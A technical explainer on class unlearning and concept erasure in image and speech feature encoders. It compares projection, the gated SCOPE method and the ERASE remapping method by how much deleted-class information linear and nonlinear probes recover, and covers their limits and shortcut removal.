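Let U be the space of directions along which the forgotten classes' means differ from one another. A projection stops linear probes from telling these classes apart only if it removes all of U. Measure the damage as the average squared change in the retained classes' scores, added up over those classes. If the features have equal variation in every direction, the smallest possible damage is

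sum over retained classes r of ‖part of wᵣ that lies in U‖²

If U is the line along (1, 0) and a retained class has the row (0.6, 0.8), erasing U damages that class by at least 0.36. If the row were (0, 1), erasing U would do no damage. The proof assumes that all classes have Gaussian features with the same covariance, but the formula also predicted the damage measured on five image and speech datasets, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.

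Because the limit applies to edits that treat every image alike, the SCOPE method adds a gate. It replaces a feature vector z with

z − g(z) · QQᵀz

where the columns of Q span the erased directions. The gate g(z) is close to 1 if the original head's highest score, ignoring the constants, is for a forgotten class, and close to 0 if it is for a retained one. On VCTK, a dataset of voices, with ten speakers to forget, the gate made this difference for a new linear head:

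| Edit | Forgotten speakers | Retained speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on every input | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| SCOPE | 0.0% | 92.4% |
| SCOPE's gate with random directions | 89.4% | 92.1% |

The gate protects the retained speakers, and the choice of directions does the forgetting.

Later results show that the usual probe in *SCOPE* can be too weak. *SCOPE* tested POUR-P, a rival projection method, on 20 forgotten CIFAR-100 classes. The harmonic mean of retain accuracy and forget error implies that the probe recognised at most about 7% of images from those classes, assuming the new head was no more accurate on retained classes than the old one. Cai and colleagues, from the same group, later measured 77.9% for POUR-P with the same network, dataset and number of forgotten classes. A likely explanation is that the earlier probe was trained too little.

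SCOPE's result looks more robust than POUR-P's. A separate probe that only had to distinguish the 20 forgotten classes was 3.8% accurate after SCOPE (chance is 5%) and 99.9% accurate after POUR-P. With fully trained linear probes, SCOPE also had the lowest recovery in all 20 comparisons with 10 or 20 forgotten classes. Against nonlinear probes, SCOPE is only meant to reveal no more than a retrained model does, and it mostly succeeds.

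The gate could not remove class information by setting the features of every forgotten image to zero. This would remove all the differences between those images, but zeros would then mark a forgotten class. If only one class was forgotten, a new head would learn to predict that class whenever it received zeros.

### Moving a class onto the remaining ones

ERASE avoids leaving such a mark by making the forgotten images' features look like those of other classes. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that explains what this requires. Suppose the edit sends a share π of a forgotten class's images to a particular remaining class. Even the best possible probe recognises those images at a rate of at most

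KL ÷ (π − 1 − ln π)

where KL is the divergence between the edited features and the real features of that remaining class. If the images are spread evenly over 80 remaining classes and the divergence is 0.1, the bound is 2.9%. With nine remaining classes it is 7.6%. The divergence is zero only if the edited features have the same distribution, so matching the mean is not enough.

When the original head assigns an image to a forgotten class, ERASE makes these changes to its feature vector:

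1. It removes every direction that has no effect on the original head's scores.
2. It picks a remaining class at random and keeps that choice if the same image comes back.
3. It subtracts the forgotten class's mean, stretches or shrinks the difference to fit the target's spread, and adds the target's mean.
4. It moves the result along the target's row in W until the original head gives the target a probability of at least 99.999%.

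In one dimension, if the forgotten class has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, a feature value of 13 becomes 4 + (1 ÷ 2) × (13 − 10) = 5.5. Images whose features differed before still have different features afterwards, which keeps the features useful for other tasks.

ERASE estimates the target's mean and spread from the head's weights, the forgotten images and two overall statistics, so the service needs no retained images. ERASE-M, the other version, uses a mean and covariance that the service stored for every class before the request. The table compares ERASE with other methods on CIFAR-100 with 20 classes removed, using a new linear head. R-ESC moves the forgotten classes' means onto those of the remaining classes but does not change their spread, and LOFT learns a projection.

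| Method | Forgotten classes | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| POUR-P | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| LOFT | 56.3% | 71.5% |
| R-ESC | 1.1% | 69.6% |
| ERASE | 0.06% | 78.1% |

ERASE scores lowest on the forgotten classes and highest on the retained ones, so this test shows no trade-off. Across all 21 settings, an MLP recovers 3.0% after ERASE and 0.09% after ERASE-M.

After ERASE, the recipient can still often tell that an image belongs to some deleted class. With 20 deleted classes, a detector trained to do this reached an AUC of 90.4% (50% is chance), though another probe could hardly tell which of the 20 it was. When only one class is deleted, detecting the deletion also identifies the class, and the AUC was still 80.5%. ERASE-M brings the AUC close to 50%, but it requires storing statistics on every class in advance.

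The edited model also gives confident wrong answers by design. If a face-recognition service deletes a customer, ERASE makes the model's head identify that person's photographs as another customer chosen at random. This would be unacceptable in a service that opens doors or flags suspects, which should return "unknown" instead, even though that reveals more.

Finally, ERASE edits only the features that the service sends out and leaves the weights alone. With either ERASE or SCOPE, anyone who has the weights can skip the edit and read the class as easily as before, so neither method deletes the information from a model whose weights are published.

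### When a new head is enough

When a model relies on a shortcut and ships with a fixed head, repairing the head is often better than changing the features. Removing the background from a bird classifier's features would risk damaging the information about the bird, with little benefit to users who see only the final label. The owner still needs to check the new head on normal images, since Lu and Ji's retrained head lost 31 points on those images in CelebA.

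If other people can attach their own heads to the encoder, its features have to change, because a head trained on skewed data can restore the shortcut. For linear heads, a first step that takes little compute is to project out two directions, the difference between the mean features of landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the same difference for waterbirds. The owner should estimate both from balanced images, then train new heads on deliberately skewed data and measure worst-group accuracy. If nonlinear heads still use the background, or the projection harms bird recognition, the owner will have to retrain the encoder.

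For a deleted class, the choice of method depends on what the company releases. If users only see labels, masking the class's score hides the class from them with almost no downside, though it does not undo the influence of the data. If users receive features, ERASE-M gives the strongest protection in these comparisons. If they receive weights, the weights themselves must change, which leaves COLA, layer reset, DAMP or training a new network. The company should then run the new-head and further-training tests on the exact files it will release.
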